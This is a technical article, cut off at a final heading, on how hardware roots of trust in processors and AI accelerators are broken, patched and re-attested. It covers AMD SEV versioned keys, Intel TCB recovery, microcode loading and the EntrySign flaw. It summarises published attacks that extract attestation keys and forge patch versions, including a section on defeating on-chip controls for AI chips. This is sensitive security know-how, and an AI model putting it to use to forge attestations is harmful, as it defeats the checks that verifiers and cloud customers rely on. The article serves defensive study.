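# Patching, revocation and recovery after a hardware root of trust is broken

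## What a hardware root of trust is and how one can break

A hardware root of trust is the parts of a chip that everyone has to trust without proof, because every other check on the chip starts from them. It usually consists of the first code the chip runs, secret keys set at the factory, and the logic that decides whether to accept an update. Phones, game consoles, factory controllers, cloud servers and AI accelerators all contain one. The US standards agency NIST, in *Roots of Trust* (2016), calls such components "inherently trusted" and concludes that they must be secure by design. Makers put many of them in hardware so that malicious software cannot tamper with them, but this often prevents the makers from repairing them.

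### From power-on to a signed statement

When someone switches on an iPhone, its main processor first runs code from the boot ROM, a memory whose contents are fixed in the silicon at the factory. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the steps that follow. The boot ROM contains Apple's public key. Apple signs its software with the matching private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The boot ROM checks the signature on the next program, the bootloader, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system in the same way. If a check fails, the phone enters a recovery mode and the user has to restore it from a computer. Engineers call this sequence secure boot.

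Many chips store a hash of the key in fuses instead of storing the key itself in the boot ROM. The hash is a short fingerprint that in practice no other key will match, and fuses are bits on the chip that can be programmed once and never reset. Texas Instruments' *Secure Boot* describes how the company's Arm-based processors use the hash. A new program arrives with a certificate containing a public key. The chip computes the hash of that key and compares it with the hash in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the program's signature. Fuses also hold secret keys, and counters that stop a chip from accepting old versions of its software. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design for data-centre chips to which AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia have contributed, allots 512 bits of fuses to a secret random seed for each chip and 384 to the hash of the maker's key (CHIPS Alliance, 2024). The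 seed is stored in scrambled form, and the hardware unscrambles it only at a cold start.

Secure boot on its own tells a distant party nothing. For that the chip needs attestation, a signed statement about what it is and what it is running. The raw material is a measurement: before any program starts, the program already running takes a hash of it. Caliptra then builds these measurements into the keys themselves. At each stage the chip computes

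next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next program and other state)

where HMAC is a keyed hash, whose output nobody can compute without the current secret. When the boot ROM hands over to the first updatable program, the "other state" includes whether anyone has opened the chip's debugging features. From the new secret the chip derives a new key pair, and the earlier stage signs a certificate that ties the new public key to the hash it measured. The earlier secret stays hidden from the later program. Change one bit of the firmware (the chip's own low-level software) and the chip ends up with a different key, so altered firmware cannot sign as if it were the original.

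Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, works similarly. Nvidia publishes little about the chip's internals, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs them from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic. A small security processor on the chip starts from its own boot ROM, then checks the firmware of the GPU's control processor. The factory burns a unique identity key into each chip. The chip also combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive an attestation key, the private key that signs the chip's statements.

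The verifier at the other end receives a chain of five certificates leading up to Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root with its own stored copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one. It then checks with an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain, meaning told verifiers to stop accepting it. After these checks, it reads the attestation report, which can hold up to 64 measurements, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

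Attestation is mainly used with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Intel sells two, SGX and TDX, and AMD sells SEV-SNP. *SoK*, a survey of these designs by Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022), uses the term trusted computing base (TCB) for all the hardware and software that the protection depends on. The TCB can span more than one chip. An H100 GPU in its protected mode works only together with a TEE on the server's main processor, so anyone who breaks into that TEE has also broken the GPU's protection, as Gu and colleagues point out. Schneider and colleagues describe a measurement as a fingerprint of a program's initial state, so it shows what the chip loaded but not what an attacker did to the program afterward.

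### The maker, the owner and the verifier

Three parties have a stake in a hardware root of trust. The maker designs the chip, sets its secrets and signs its updates. The owner physically holds the chip and runs it. The verifier checks attestations from outside and decides whether to trust the chip. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the internet standard on remote attestation, splits the verifier's job between one party that appraises the evidence and another that acts on the result, though the same organisation can do both. According to the standard, each layer of a device attests to the layer above it, but nothing on the device can attest to the lowest layer, so the verifier normally relies on the maker's claims about it.

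In some uses of a hardware root of trust, the device's owner is the attacker rather than the victim. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model inside its devices and wants to keep customers from reading it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes blockchain networks that let any machine join if it presents a good attestation, so that nobody has to trust the machine's operator. An owner who attacks the device has physical access to the chip for as long as the work takes. Such an owner also has no reason to install a security fix, and most repair methods implicitly assume that the owner wants the repair.

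Chip makers differ in which attacks they promise to resist. CHIPS Alliance includes in Caliptra's threat model attackers who disturb a chip's voltage or listen to its electromagnetic emissions, but excludes those who open the package. Nvidia's threat model for the H100, as described by Gu and colleagues, assumes the attacker can reflash firmware, intercept traffic to the GPU and pull the card from its slot, but also excludes probing inside the package. Intel and AMD promise less. SecurityWeek reported that both responded to the work of Chuang and colleagues by placing attacks that need physical access outside their threat models, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that position for Intel processors. Schneider and colleagues found in 2022 that no TEE design defended against attackers willing to strip a chip layer by layer. A verifier facing a hostile owner is therefore often relying on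 protection that the chip's maker never offered.

### Six ways a root of trust can fail

The mildest failure is a bug in firmware that the maker signed. An attacker who exploits it gains access to whatever that firmware could reach, which may include data and keys. The boot ROM and fuses still work, so the maker can write a corrected version and sign it. Until then, the chip's attestations correctly report that the firmware is genuine, but the verifier has to learn from another source that this version is unsafe.

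A flaw in the update checker is more fundamental, because the chip will then accept code the maker never signed. Google researchers found such a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode, the low-level code that defines how a processor's instructions behave. In the conference talk *EntrySign*, Google engineer spq (2025) explained that the flaw let the team run its own microcode on every AMD generation from Zen to Zen 5 and so change what instructions do. AMD could still repair the flaw, but according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the usual operating-system update cannot fully resolve it because the faulty check happens too early. A complete fix needs new start-up firmware (the BIOS) from the computer's manufacturer.

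An attacker can steal a chip's attestation key without tampering with the chip's code. Chuang and colleagues did this to Intel servers by observing the encrypted traffic between processor and memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. The servers were fully patched, and Intel's attestation service rated them "UpToDate". With a key from one server, the researchers could sign false reports for unprotected software running on any computer. A verifier can refuse that key once someone reports it, but the weakness that exposed it remains. Intel indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors.

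One extracted secret does far more damage when a whole product line shares it. The Siemens S7-1500, a family of industrial controllers, is the standard example. According to researchers cited in MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, every controller carries exactly the same cryptographic material, so the security chip from one unit can produce tampered firmware that is valid for another. MITRE lists the case under roots of trust that nobody can patch, whereas Siemens (2023) classifies it as the lack of an unchangeable root of trust and stresses that an attacker needs physical access. Siemens's remedy was to release new hardware versions of several models with a different secure boot mechanism. Researchers at the security firm Claroty had separately extracted a private key built into the S7-1200 and S7-1500 lines and warned that it could compromise both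 irreparably, according to Tech Newsday's *Hard-coded keys in some Siemens PLCs can be cracked, say researchers* (2022).

A flaw in the boot ROM gives the attacker control before any check has run. The maker can still update every later program, but the attacker already has control when those programs load. MITRE gives the example of the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch, which could be fixed only in newly made consoles. Since the boot ROM takes the first measurement and handles the identity key, an attacker who controls it may be able to make the chip attest to anything.

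The last failure is a leak of the maker's private signing key, which can happen even if the chip has no flaw. Whoever has the key can sign firmware that every chip with the matching hash in its fuses will accept. The maker cannot change the hash once the fuses are burned, but a careful design provides a way to replace a leaked key. In the Caliptra boot ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance, a single fused hash covers four keys of one type and thirty-two of another, and a separate fuse mask for the set lets the maker retire one key and move to the next. Someone still has to burn that mask on each chip in the field, which a hostile owner will not do.

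A leaked signing key is in one respect less serious than a boot ROM flaw, because the boot ROM still correctly measures firmware signed with the stolen key. That firmware's hash will not be among the manufacturer's reference values, so a verifier that compares hashes can reject it. This defence fails if the attacker also has the key that signs the reference values.

| What fails | What it exposes | What the maker can still change |
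|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware with a bug | Data and keys within that program's reach | The firmware, by a signed update |
| The update checker | A way to install code the maker never signed | The checker, if intact earlier code can load a corrected one |
| One chip's attestation key | Forged reports in that chip's name | Which keys verifiers accept; not the secret in the fuses |
| A secret shared by a product line | Every unit in the line | Firmware that relies on the secret, in some designs; otherwise only new hardware |
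| The boot ROM | All later code, and possibly the fused secrets | Later firmware; the ROM itself only in new chips |
| The maker's signing key | Every chip that accepts the key | The key in use, if the fuses allow for a spare |

### Fixed, provably fixed, and safe from old secrets

When a company announces that it has patched a flaw, it usually means that the flaw is gone from machines that install the update. A verifier also needs to know whether someone can remotely tell a patched chip from an unpatched one, and whether secrets that attackers copied before the patch still work. Patches succeed on some of these three points and fail on others more often than one might expect.

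A verifier cannot always tell whether a flaw has been fixed. Intel's SGX depends on software and processor firmware, which updates can replace, and on the processor's logic, which nobody can replace. Intel runs a process called TCB recovery so that outsiders can determine whether a platform has its updates. For certain flaws, however, part of the fix belongs in the customer's own program, and a verifier cannot use Intel's service to check for it because the service returns the same warning, "SWHardeningNeeded", whether or not the program has the fix. Conversely, the servers in the work of Chuang and colleagues had every available update, and the service confirmed this, but the attacker still had the key.

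A firmware patch does not protect secrets that were stolen before it was installed. Suppose an attacker uses a firmware bug to copy an attestation key in March, and the maker ships a patch in April. The attacker can still sign statements with the copied key, including the false statement that the chip has installed the April patch. Designs that derive keys from firmware measurements reduce this problem, because new firmware produces a new key and verifiers can stop accepting the old one. But if the attacker also obtained the secret in the chip's fuses, they can derive the new key too.

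CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that the identity Caliptra derives from its factory seed is "not renewable". As a partial remedy, Caliptra has spare fuses that a buyer can fill with random bits on delivery. These give the chip a second identity that a thief who stole only the seed cannot compute. This protects an honest buyer from a dishonest supply chain, but does little to protect a verifier when the buyer is dishonest.

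### The same parts in AI chips

An on-chip control is a mechanism in an AI chip that reports, limits or licenses its use on behalf of someone other than the owner. To work against an unwilling owner, it would need an identity the owner cannot copy, firmware the owner cannot replace and reports the owner cannot forge. On the H100, these come from the fused identity key, the boot ROM and the attestation key, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation on the next generation as also resting on the maker's root of trust. Nvidia built these features to protect a cloud customer's data from whoever runs the server. A control would use them against the owner, who has more to gain from breaking them and all the access needed to try. Chuang and colleagues have already shown one way such a check can fail. They forged reports for the Intel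 processor, which let them present the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own and run AI workloads with no TEE protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. The secret they had stolen came from the Intel processor, so a control that relies on the server's main processor to verify the GPU depends on two roots of trust, from two makers.

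## How a repaired chip proves that it has been repaired

Outsiders could not tell whether AMD's first Epyc server processors, the Naples series, had been repaired. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) extracted the attestation keys of three such processors through a flaw in firmware that AMD had signed. AMD had already fixed the flaw in newer firmware, but the stolen keys did not depend on the firmware version and stayed valid for the life of the processor.

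The keys belonged to Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), the predecessor of SEV-SNP. SEV encrypts the memory of a customer's rented virtual machine with a key that the cloud provider's software cannot access. A small Arm processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages these memory keys. Its boot ROM loads a boot loader, which loads the SEV firmware. The firmware authenticates the machine with an attestation key that it derives from a 32-byte secret in the fuses, and AMD publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The provider is the chip's owner, and the customer is the verifier.

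A key stolen from one chip could be used to attack virtual machines on other servers. A provider could run a customer's virtual machine on a server without SEV and still pass the customer's checks. Buhren and colleagues point out that providers have a commercial motive to do this, because virtual machines under SEV cannot share identical pages of memory and so cost more to host. A rogue administrator could also attack servers that had no flaw. SEV lets a provider move a running virtual machine to another server if the customer's policy allows it, and the sending server encrypts the memory for whichever machine presents a valid certificate. An administrator who had extracted a key from any SEV processor could pose as the destination and decrypt the memory.

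AMD had other tools besides the patch, but none solved the problem. It told the researchers that it could burn fuses to make chips reject firmware signed with the old key. But customers could not check remotely whether the provider had done this, and attestation keys copied earlier would still have worked. Customers could also require a minimum version of SEV, but the SEV firmware itself enforced that requirement, so an attacker who had replaced the firmware could report any version. Any evidence of a repair was ultimately signed with a key that the attacker might also have.

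### A different key for each version

Buhren and colleagues proposed making the key itself depend on the firmware version. In their design the chip computes

S1 = KDF(boot loader version, fused secret)

S2 = KDF(SEV firmware version, S1)

attestation key = KDF(S2)

where KDF is a key derivation function, which nobody can run backwards. The boot ROM computes S1, and the hardware then blocks access to the fuses until the next restart. The boot loader only ever sees S1, and the SEV firmware only sees S2. AMD's key server, which also has to know the fused secret, does the same calculation and issues a certificate that lists the versions. A provider with a key stolen from a flawed version cannot match the certificate for the repaired one. AMD could even stop issuing certificates for versions it knew to be flawed.

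The proposal adds code to the boot ROM, where a mistake is permanent. The researchers thought the risk was acceptable because the ROM already read the firmware's header and the chip already had hardware for the cryptography.

AMD adopted the same idea with SEV-SNP, which arrived on the third generation of Epyc, code-named Milan. It calls the new attestation key the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, reconstructed how the chip derives it. The boot ROM starts from a 48-byte secret, s_255, which it obtains from the fuses. Each component of the firmware has a security version number (SVN) between 0 and 255. To reach version v, the chip applies SHA-384, a standard one-way hash function, 255 − v times:

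s_255 → s_254 → … → s_(v+1) → s_v

Suppose the boot loader is at version 23. The boot ROM starts with s_255 and hashes it 232 times to reach s_23. An attacker who breaks into this boot loader and reads s_23 can keep hashing it to get s_22 and every lower value down to s_0. To get s_24, the attacker would need to find the input whose hash is s_23, but there is no known practical way to invert SHA-384. When AMD fixes the flaw, it labels the new boot loader version 24. The boot ROM then stops one hash earlier, at s_24, which the attacker cannot compute from s_23.

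Unlike the 2019 proposal, in which keys for different versions are unrelated, AMD's chain allows all the older secrets to be derived from a newer one. AMD uses this for backward compatibility. An updated machine can report an older version if its operator asks, but the firmware does not let it report a newer one. The drawback is that a break at version 24 exposes the keys for versions 0 to 24 instead of one key. This matters little as long as verifiers reject the old versions.

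### Why the order of components matters

A Milan processor has more than one piece of firmware to account for. Its version string has eight slots, three of which were in use in the firmware that Buhren and Krachenfels examined: the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. The chip handles them one after another. Once it has reached s_23 for the boot loader, it computes

t_255 = SHA-384(eight zero bytes followed by s_23)

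and uses t_255 as the starting point of a second chain for the next slot. The zero bytes keep the chains apart. Without them, the extra hash would simply turn s_23 into s_22. A machine with boot loader 23 and SEV firmware 10 would then end up with the same key as a machine with boot loader 22 and SEV firmware 11.

The slots follow the order in which the programs start. The boot ROM reads the boot loader's version and hashes it into the secret before the boot loader runs, and the boot loader does the same for the SEV firmware. Each program therefore receives a secret that already includes its own version, and it cannot reverse the hash. If the boot loader's version came last, the boot loader would hold a secret that did not yet include it, and a flawed boot loader could pass as a repaired one by hashing in the repaired version's number.

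A program can, however, report false versions for the programs that start after it. Buhren and Krachenfels note that someone with an older boot loader's secret can produce a valid key for that boot loader combined with SEV firmware 255 and microcode 255, versions that do not exist. They do not consider this a vulnerability, because the report still shows an outdated boot loader, which had more control over the chip than anything loaded after it. Their argument holds only if verifiers refuse outdated boot loaders. A customer who checks the SEV firmware's version but not the boot loader's will accept the forgery.

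The table shows what an attacker in different positions can claim, and how a customer should respond if they require boot loader 24 or later and SEV firmware 11 or later.

| Where the attacker's code runs | Version combinations the attacker can claim | Customer's response |
|---|---|---|
| SEV firmware 10, started by boot loader 24 | Boot loader 24 with SEV firmware 10 or lower; boot loader 23 or lower with any SEV firmware | Refuses |
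| Boot loader 23 | Boot loader 23 or lower with any SEV firmware | Refuses |
| A program that the boot ROM wrongly accepts as boot loader 255 | Every combination | Accepts |

The customer also needs the right public key. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes the service that supplies it in a certificate. The customer sends the chip's identifier and a set of version numbers, and the service generates the certificate on request instead of looking it up. A request that leaves out a version number gets a certificate for version 0, so AMD leaves it to the customer to refuse old versions. The specification also lets customers fetch certificates for versions that AMD has not yet released, so that they can update without delay, although it lists an error for version numbers above the latest. According to AMD, customers can also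 use the attestation report to check for the fix to EntrySign, the flaw in AMD's microcode checks.

### When the attacker gets in before the hashing

The case in the table's last row has happened. Buhren and Krachenfels used equipment that cost about $40 to disturb the supply voltage of the AMD Secure Processor while the boot ROM was checking AMD's public key. Occasionally, the boot ROM accepted their key instead. They could then sign their own program as a boot loader and label it version 255. The boot ROM relies on that label because AMD's signature normally guarantees it.

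For version 255 the boot ROM does no hashing on the first chain. It still withheld s_255, but it output s_254, from which the values for every lower version can be derived, and the starting point of the second chain for version 255, which covers that version. From these values the researchers computed the attestation keys of their Milan processor for every possible combination of versions. They could pass the chip off as running any patch AMD might ever release for it, so raising the version number does not lock out such an attacker.

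The attack needs physical access only once, and not to the victim's server. Buhren and Krachenfels observed that an attacker could buy an Epyc processor just to extract its key and then use the key remotely. They concluded that SEV's attestation was broken on all three generations of Epyc then on sale. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

Five years later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) got the same result on Milan using only software, by combining two flaws. A versioned key limits what an attacker can do with the first, which is in the way Milan's boot ROM decrypts firmware. This flaw lets an attacker run their own code in place of an old but genuine AMD boot loader. AMD cannot change the boot ROM, and Milan chips do not refuse old boot loaders, so the attack will always work on them. In 2021 AMD stopped shipping encrypted firmware and raised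 the boot loader's version number. Shen and Qin found that this remedy protects customers who check attestations and insist on a recent version. The boot ROM takes the version number from the old boot loader's header, so the attacker's code receives only the secret for the lowest version, and it cannot reverse the hash function to compute the newer ones.

AMD's Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors have the same boot ROM but no versioned key. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) offers no patched firmware version for them and instead recommends preventing unauthorised changes to the memory chip that stores the firmware. That may help an honest owner, but a remote verifier cannot check whether the owner has done it.

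The second flaw removed the protection on Milan as well. The hardware stopped later programs from reading the fuses that hold the root secret, but not from burning more of them. Shen and Qin used this in one attack to make the chip accept their own signing key, and so a boot loader labelled 255, and in another to work out the fused secret itself. Either attack let them forge reports for any version, including versions AMD had not released.

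AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. That reasoning is hard to accept, because the old flaw was harmless to verifiers only while the root secret stayed out of reach, and the new flaw exposes that secret. Current firmware blocks the attack's first step, but an owner who wants the key can install the old firmware. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), lists a failure of AMD's own root of trust among the risks that SEV-SNP does not cover, and cites the extraction of the root secret on first-generation SEV-SNP processors as proof that the risk is real.

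A versioned key also helps only if the maker raises the version number. In August 2026 AMD disclosed another flaw, reported by Shen, that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists the fixed release and a "Platform Info" bit for each main processor line, and notes that the Milan package leaves the boot loader's version number unchanged. The key is derived from that number but not from the bit, which is only part of the message the key signs. If an attacker can exploit the older package at the boot loader stage, they obtain the same secret as a patched machine and can sign a report with the bit set.

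### Keys bound to the code itself

The 2021 attack succeeded because the key depended on a version label that the researchers could write themselves. Buhren and Krachenfels therefore recommended replacing the label with a hash of the program. They took the idea from DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a model published by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Caliptra derives its keys this way, so a different program gets a different secret whatever its version label.

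Under DICE, the 2021 attackers could still have run their own program, but the boot ROM would have given it a secret derived from the program's hash. AMD would never have issued a certificate for the resulting key. DICE would have stopped Shen and Qin's boot loader labelled 255 in the same way.

It would not have stopped them from working out the fused secret. Someone who has that secret can compute the genuine key from AMD's published firmware. For that route, Shen and Qin instead propose hardware that blocks any writing to these fuses after manufacture, or mandatory error checks that would detect the changes. Either would require new chips or fuse settings made at the factory. DICE also depends on the boot ROM measuring the right program, so an attacker who can disturb the ROM during that step may defeat DICE.

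Binding keys to code makes updates more cumbersome. Buhren and Krachenfels note that any change to the firmware produces a new key, even if the change doesn't affect security. An updated machine can no longer report an older version, because the old secret cannot be derived from the new one. Shen and Qin add that the maker cannot ship several releases under one version number. Customers also could no longer fetch certificates in advance, because the hash can't be computed until AMD has finished the firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels concede that they cannot fully judge the trade-off without knowing AMD's requirements. The case for DICE is strong, though, if the owner may be the attacker, because an owner has the time and physical access to make a boot ROM accept a false label.

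### Intel's certification key

Intel built version-dependent keys into SGX before AMD did so for SEV-SNP. *TEE* (Anati, 2016), a talk by an Intel engineer, explains that after a security fix to its firmware, the processor derives new keys from its hardware root key with a one-way function. One of them, the sealing key, encrypts data that a protected program stores outside the processor. As in AMD's chain, each version can compute the keys of older versions but not those of newer ones. Anati explains that a program needs the older keys after an update to open data it saved before.

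Intel uses two keys where AMD uses a single attestation key. Intel (2020) defines a Provisioning Certification Key, which is unique to a processor and its current set of versions. This key signs proofs that an attestation key comes from genuine hardware, and the attestation key signs the statements that verifiers see. Intel issues a certificate for each version level, which lists sixteen component version numbers and the version number of the program that uses the certification key. The certificate also contains an identifier that stays the same across updates, so outsiders can recognise a machine as the same one after its repair.

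The split adds work after each fix. In the system Anati describes, a processor with new firmware has to register a new attestation key with Intel's server, so someone has to connect it to the network before it can prove that it is up to date. The benefit is that Intel checks the processor's new version during registration, and the old attestation key has no link to that version.

Neither the split nor the version numbers helped against the attack by Chuang and colleagues on fully updated Intel servers. A version-dependent key protects against an attacker who is stuck on an old version, but they could steal each new key the same way as the last.

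### What any recovery needs

A compromised chip can prove that it has been repaired only if three conditions hold. It must still have a secret that the attacker never accessed. It must allow only the repaired code to use that secret. The verifier must know the matching public key from a source that the attacker does not control.

Naples failed because it had one secret for all versions and the attacker had taken it. Milan met all three conditions as long as the decryption flaw was the only one. The attacker could not get the secrets for newer versions, the boot ROM released them only to boot loaders that AMD had signed as newer, and AMD's server supplied the certificates. When the voltage attack began, the attacker had not yet read the secrets for future versions, but the boot ROM released them to the wrong program. The updated Intel servers had a new key and a valid certificate, but the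 repaired code could not use the key without exposing it.

Makers can meet the condition on the public key most easily if they know the chip's secret. AMD can issue a certificate for a future version without contacting the chip, so it must hold the root secret or something equivalent. It therefore never has to ask a possibly compromised chip for its new public key, when an attacker could reply with their own key instead. But this means a copy of each chip's secret, or its equivalent, exists outside the chip, where an attacker might also find it.

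Cryptographers study the same problem in messaging under the name post-compromise security. They ask whether two people can talk privately again after an attacker has copied the keys from one of their phones. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), which collects formal definitions of security properties, defines this property using an explicit "heal" event. If the session heals at time k and Alice later sends Bob a message under a session key, the attacker can know that key only if there was a new compromise after time k.

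The definition applies quite well to chips. Healing means installing the fix, deriving the new key and having the verifier refuse the old one. If s_23 is stolen, the chip meets the definition, because an attacker would have to break in again to get s_24. If the root secret is stolen, the chip does not meet it, because the attacker can use that secret to compute every later key. The definition does not specify how a system heals, and *Bridging Theory and Practice* notes that the method differs between protocols.

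*ANCHOR* (2017), a security design for computer networks, had already extended the idea from messaging to a system that operators repair. It covers the case where an attacker has taken over a central server and the operator has since patched and rebuilt it. The server should then be able to set up secure connections with the rest of the network again, without anyone reinstalling the other devices. The design assumes that the operator wants the repair. A chip's owner may not want it, but the versioned key still lets the verifier tell that the repair is missing.

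A more basic difference is where the new secret comes from. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026), a review of key distribution, describes systems that recover by mixing in fresh randomness over paths the attacker has not compromised. It also describes chains of hashes that keep a stolen key from revealing future ones, which is closer to AMD's design. AMD's chain adds no randomness after manufacture. The secret for version 24 could already be derived from the fuses when the chip left the factory, and an update only gives the new boot loader access to it. The unused secrets therefore stay secret only as long as the root stays hidden. The review describes the same limit in networks that depend on a central master key, where the operator has to reissue every dependent key after a compromise and often has to enrol the devices again.

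A new secret can come from outside the chip, but someone has to deliver it safely. AMD offers cloud providers an alternative attestation key that does not start from the chip's fuses. According to the *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), AMD derives this key from a random-looking 256-bit seed, with a different seed for each combination of provider and processor line. Shen and Qin report that the chip receives the key over a channel protected by the chip's own versioned key. Someone who has extracted the root secret can compute that versioned key and so, presumably, read the replacement during delivery.

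## Microcode and firmware patches, and stopping a return to old versions

A versioned key can prove a repair only if someone has installed the patch and the chip can still tell the maker's patches from forgeries. A microcode patch must be installed and checked again every time the processor starts. The processor's original microcode is in a ROM that nobody can rewrite, so makers correct it with small signed patches that override parts of it. They send each patch to computer manufacturers, who build it into their start-up firmware, and to operating system distributors.

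Software loads a patch by giving the processor the patch's address in memory. The processor copies the patch into internal storage, checks its signature and, if the signature is valid, starts using the new microcode. Intel notes that a power reset wipes the microcode state, so the machine has to load the patch again at every boot.

### Firmware or operating system

Intel's *microcode update guidance* describes five points at which a machine can load a patch. First, the processor can find a suitable patch in the flash chip that holds the firmware and load it before running the firmware's first instruction. The firmware can also load one before it sets up the machine's memory. On newer processors, the firmware must load the patch again after setting up memory if the owner wants to use SGX, because the patch may then check how the memory is configured. The operating system can load a newer patch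 shortly after it takes over, before it starts any programs or virtual machines. Finally, an administrator can load a patch while the machine is in normal use.

Intel prefers to load microcode patches as early as possible, because some parts of a patch have no effect if loaded later. The same patch can therefore fix a flaw on a machine that loads it from firmware but not on one that loads it from the operating system.

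A fix delivered through firmware has to pass through the computer's manufacturer, which can delay it. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, sgx.fail's survey of attacks on SGX, looked at six common flaws and found that manufacturers took almost two months to release updates. Some products got the fix before the flaw became public, but for others it took several months. An operating system can often deliver a patch sooner. It can also patch computers that their manufacturers no longer support, a use that Yu, Petkov and Raj mention in *The Linux Microcode Loader*.

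A remote verifier also needs the chip's attestation to reflect the patch. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* puts each fix for SGX and TDX into a category that determines what the operator has to do before the machine can prove it has the fix.

| Intel's category | How the fix arrives | What has to happen before attestation shows it |
|---|---|---|
| MCU_BIOS_TCBR | Microcode inside new firmware | The operator installs the firmware and restarts |
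| MCU_OSPL_SGX_TCBR | Microcode loaded by the operating system | The operator shuts down all SGX programs and has the processor update its version number, or restarts and loads the patch before the first SGX program |
| MCU_OSPL_TDX_TCBR | Microcode loaded by the operating system | Nothing more, if the software managing the virtual machines supports it; otherwise a restart |
| ACM_BIOS | A signed module inside new firmware | The operator installs the firmware and does a cold reset |

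Server operators can't count on avoiding firmware updates. For third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, Intel lists four flaws from its recovery rounds since February 2024 that needed action. The operating system could deliver the fix for two of them, but the other two required new firmware.

### Measuring again without a restart

A microcode patch loaded on a running server closes a flaw from then on, but an attacker may already have used the flaw to reach the memory of an SGX enclave (a protected program) or the keys the enclave depends on. For this reason, as Intel (2021) explains, SGX attestation shows the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the machine started. The processor records the microcode's security version number when someone first uses SGX, and originally only a restart could change that record.

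Intel later added an instruction, EUPDATESVN, that updates the record on a running machine. Before running it, the operator loads the patch, shuts down every enclave and marks all of SGX's protected memory as unused. If any page of that memory is still in use, the instruction fails. Otherwise the processor generates a new key to protect enclave data moved out of that memory, and records the new version number. The operator can then restart the enclaves, and their attestations show the patch.

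Linux took four years to catch up. In July 2025, *Enable automatic SVN updates for SGX enclaves* (Reshetova, 2025) still described servers that, when patched without a restart, kept reporting the vulnerable version until someone restarted them, which defeated the purpose of patching them that way. Reshetova, an Intel engineer, proposed running the instruction whenever an enclave starts on a machine with no others running. An earlier proposal would have destroyed all running enclaves after every microcode patch, even though patches seldom change the security version.

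Linux developers merged code for the instruction into a development branch that October. Reshetova's *x86/sgx* (2025) states the underlying assumption that, after any SGX-related microcode update, the operator should treat all running enclaves and SGX's internal keys as compromised.

Intel itself has confused the categories. In May 2025 its attestation service began requiring new firmware for a flaw whose fix the operating system could load, according to *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a notice by Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel. As a result, correctly patched servers could not get the best rating, and Intel scheduled the correction for August.

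### EntrySign

All of this assumes that the processor accepts only patches from its maker. AMD's Zen processors also accepted forged patches because of EntrySign, a flaw that Google researchers found in the signature check.

A patch for a Zen processor comes with AMD's public key. As in secure boot, the processor checks the key's fingerprint before using the key to check the signature on the patch's fingerprint. Both fingerprints should come from a hash function, but AMD used CMAC, a message authentication code.

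Two parties who share a secret key can use a message authentication code such as CMAC to detect changes to their messages, because someone without the key can't produce the right code for an altered message. CMAC doesn't protect against someone who has the key, because that person can follow the intermediate steps of the calculation and adjust a different message until its code matches. Every Zen processor needs the key to check a microcode patch, so an attacker who extracts it from one chip can use it against all the others that share it.

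The key from an old Zen 1 processor turned out to be the example key in NIST's publication on CMAC, according to Google's account, which Solar Designer (2025) quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a post to a security mailing list. AMD had reused the key until at least Zen 4. With it, the researchers made their own public keys with the same fingerprint as AMD's, and a patch that matched a signature AMD had made for something else.

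Loading a forged patch requires administrator rights on the machine itself, outside any virtual machine. On a rented server, the cloud provider has those rights. Forged microcode can expose the data of the processor's most privileged software, according to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025). Forged microcode can also let an attacker break into virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. Google's demonstration made the instruction that supplies random numbers always return 4. The researchers also made the instruction mark each number as invalid, so that correctly written programs would reject the number.

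Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December. The flaw became public early, on 21 January 2025, when Tavis Ormandy, one of its finders, wrote that a computer manufacturer seemed to have leaked the patch. Asus had listed the patch on a download page, and removed the mention within a day or so. Google and AMD disclosed the flaw on 3 February, 131 days after the report. The advisory omitted the details, which were held back until 5 March to give users time to re-establish trust in their protected workloads.

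The first disclosure covered Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 to its SEV bulletin on 7 April. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reported that AMD had already sent motherboard makers new firmware for desktop chips, while the SEV fix for Zen 5 servers was still to come. Board makers then needed time to fit the firmware to each model and test it. At first only MSI had it ready, for some of its boards, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*.

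### How AMD replaced the check

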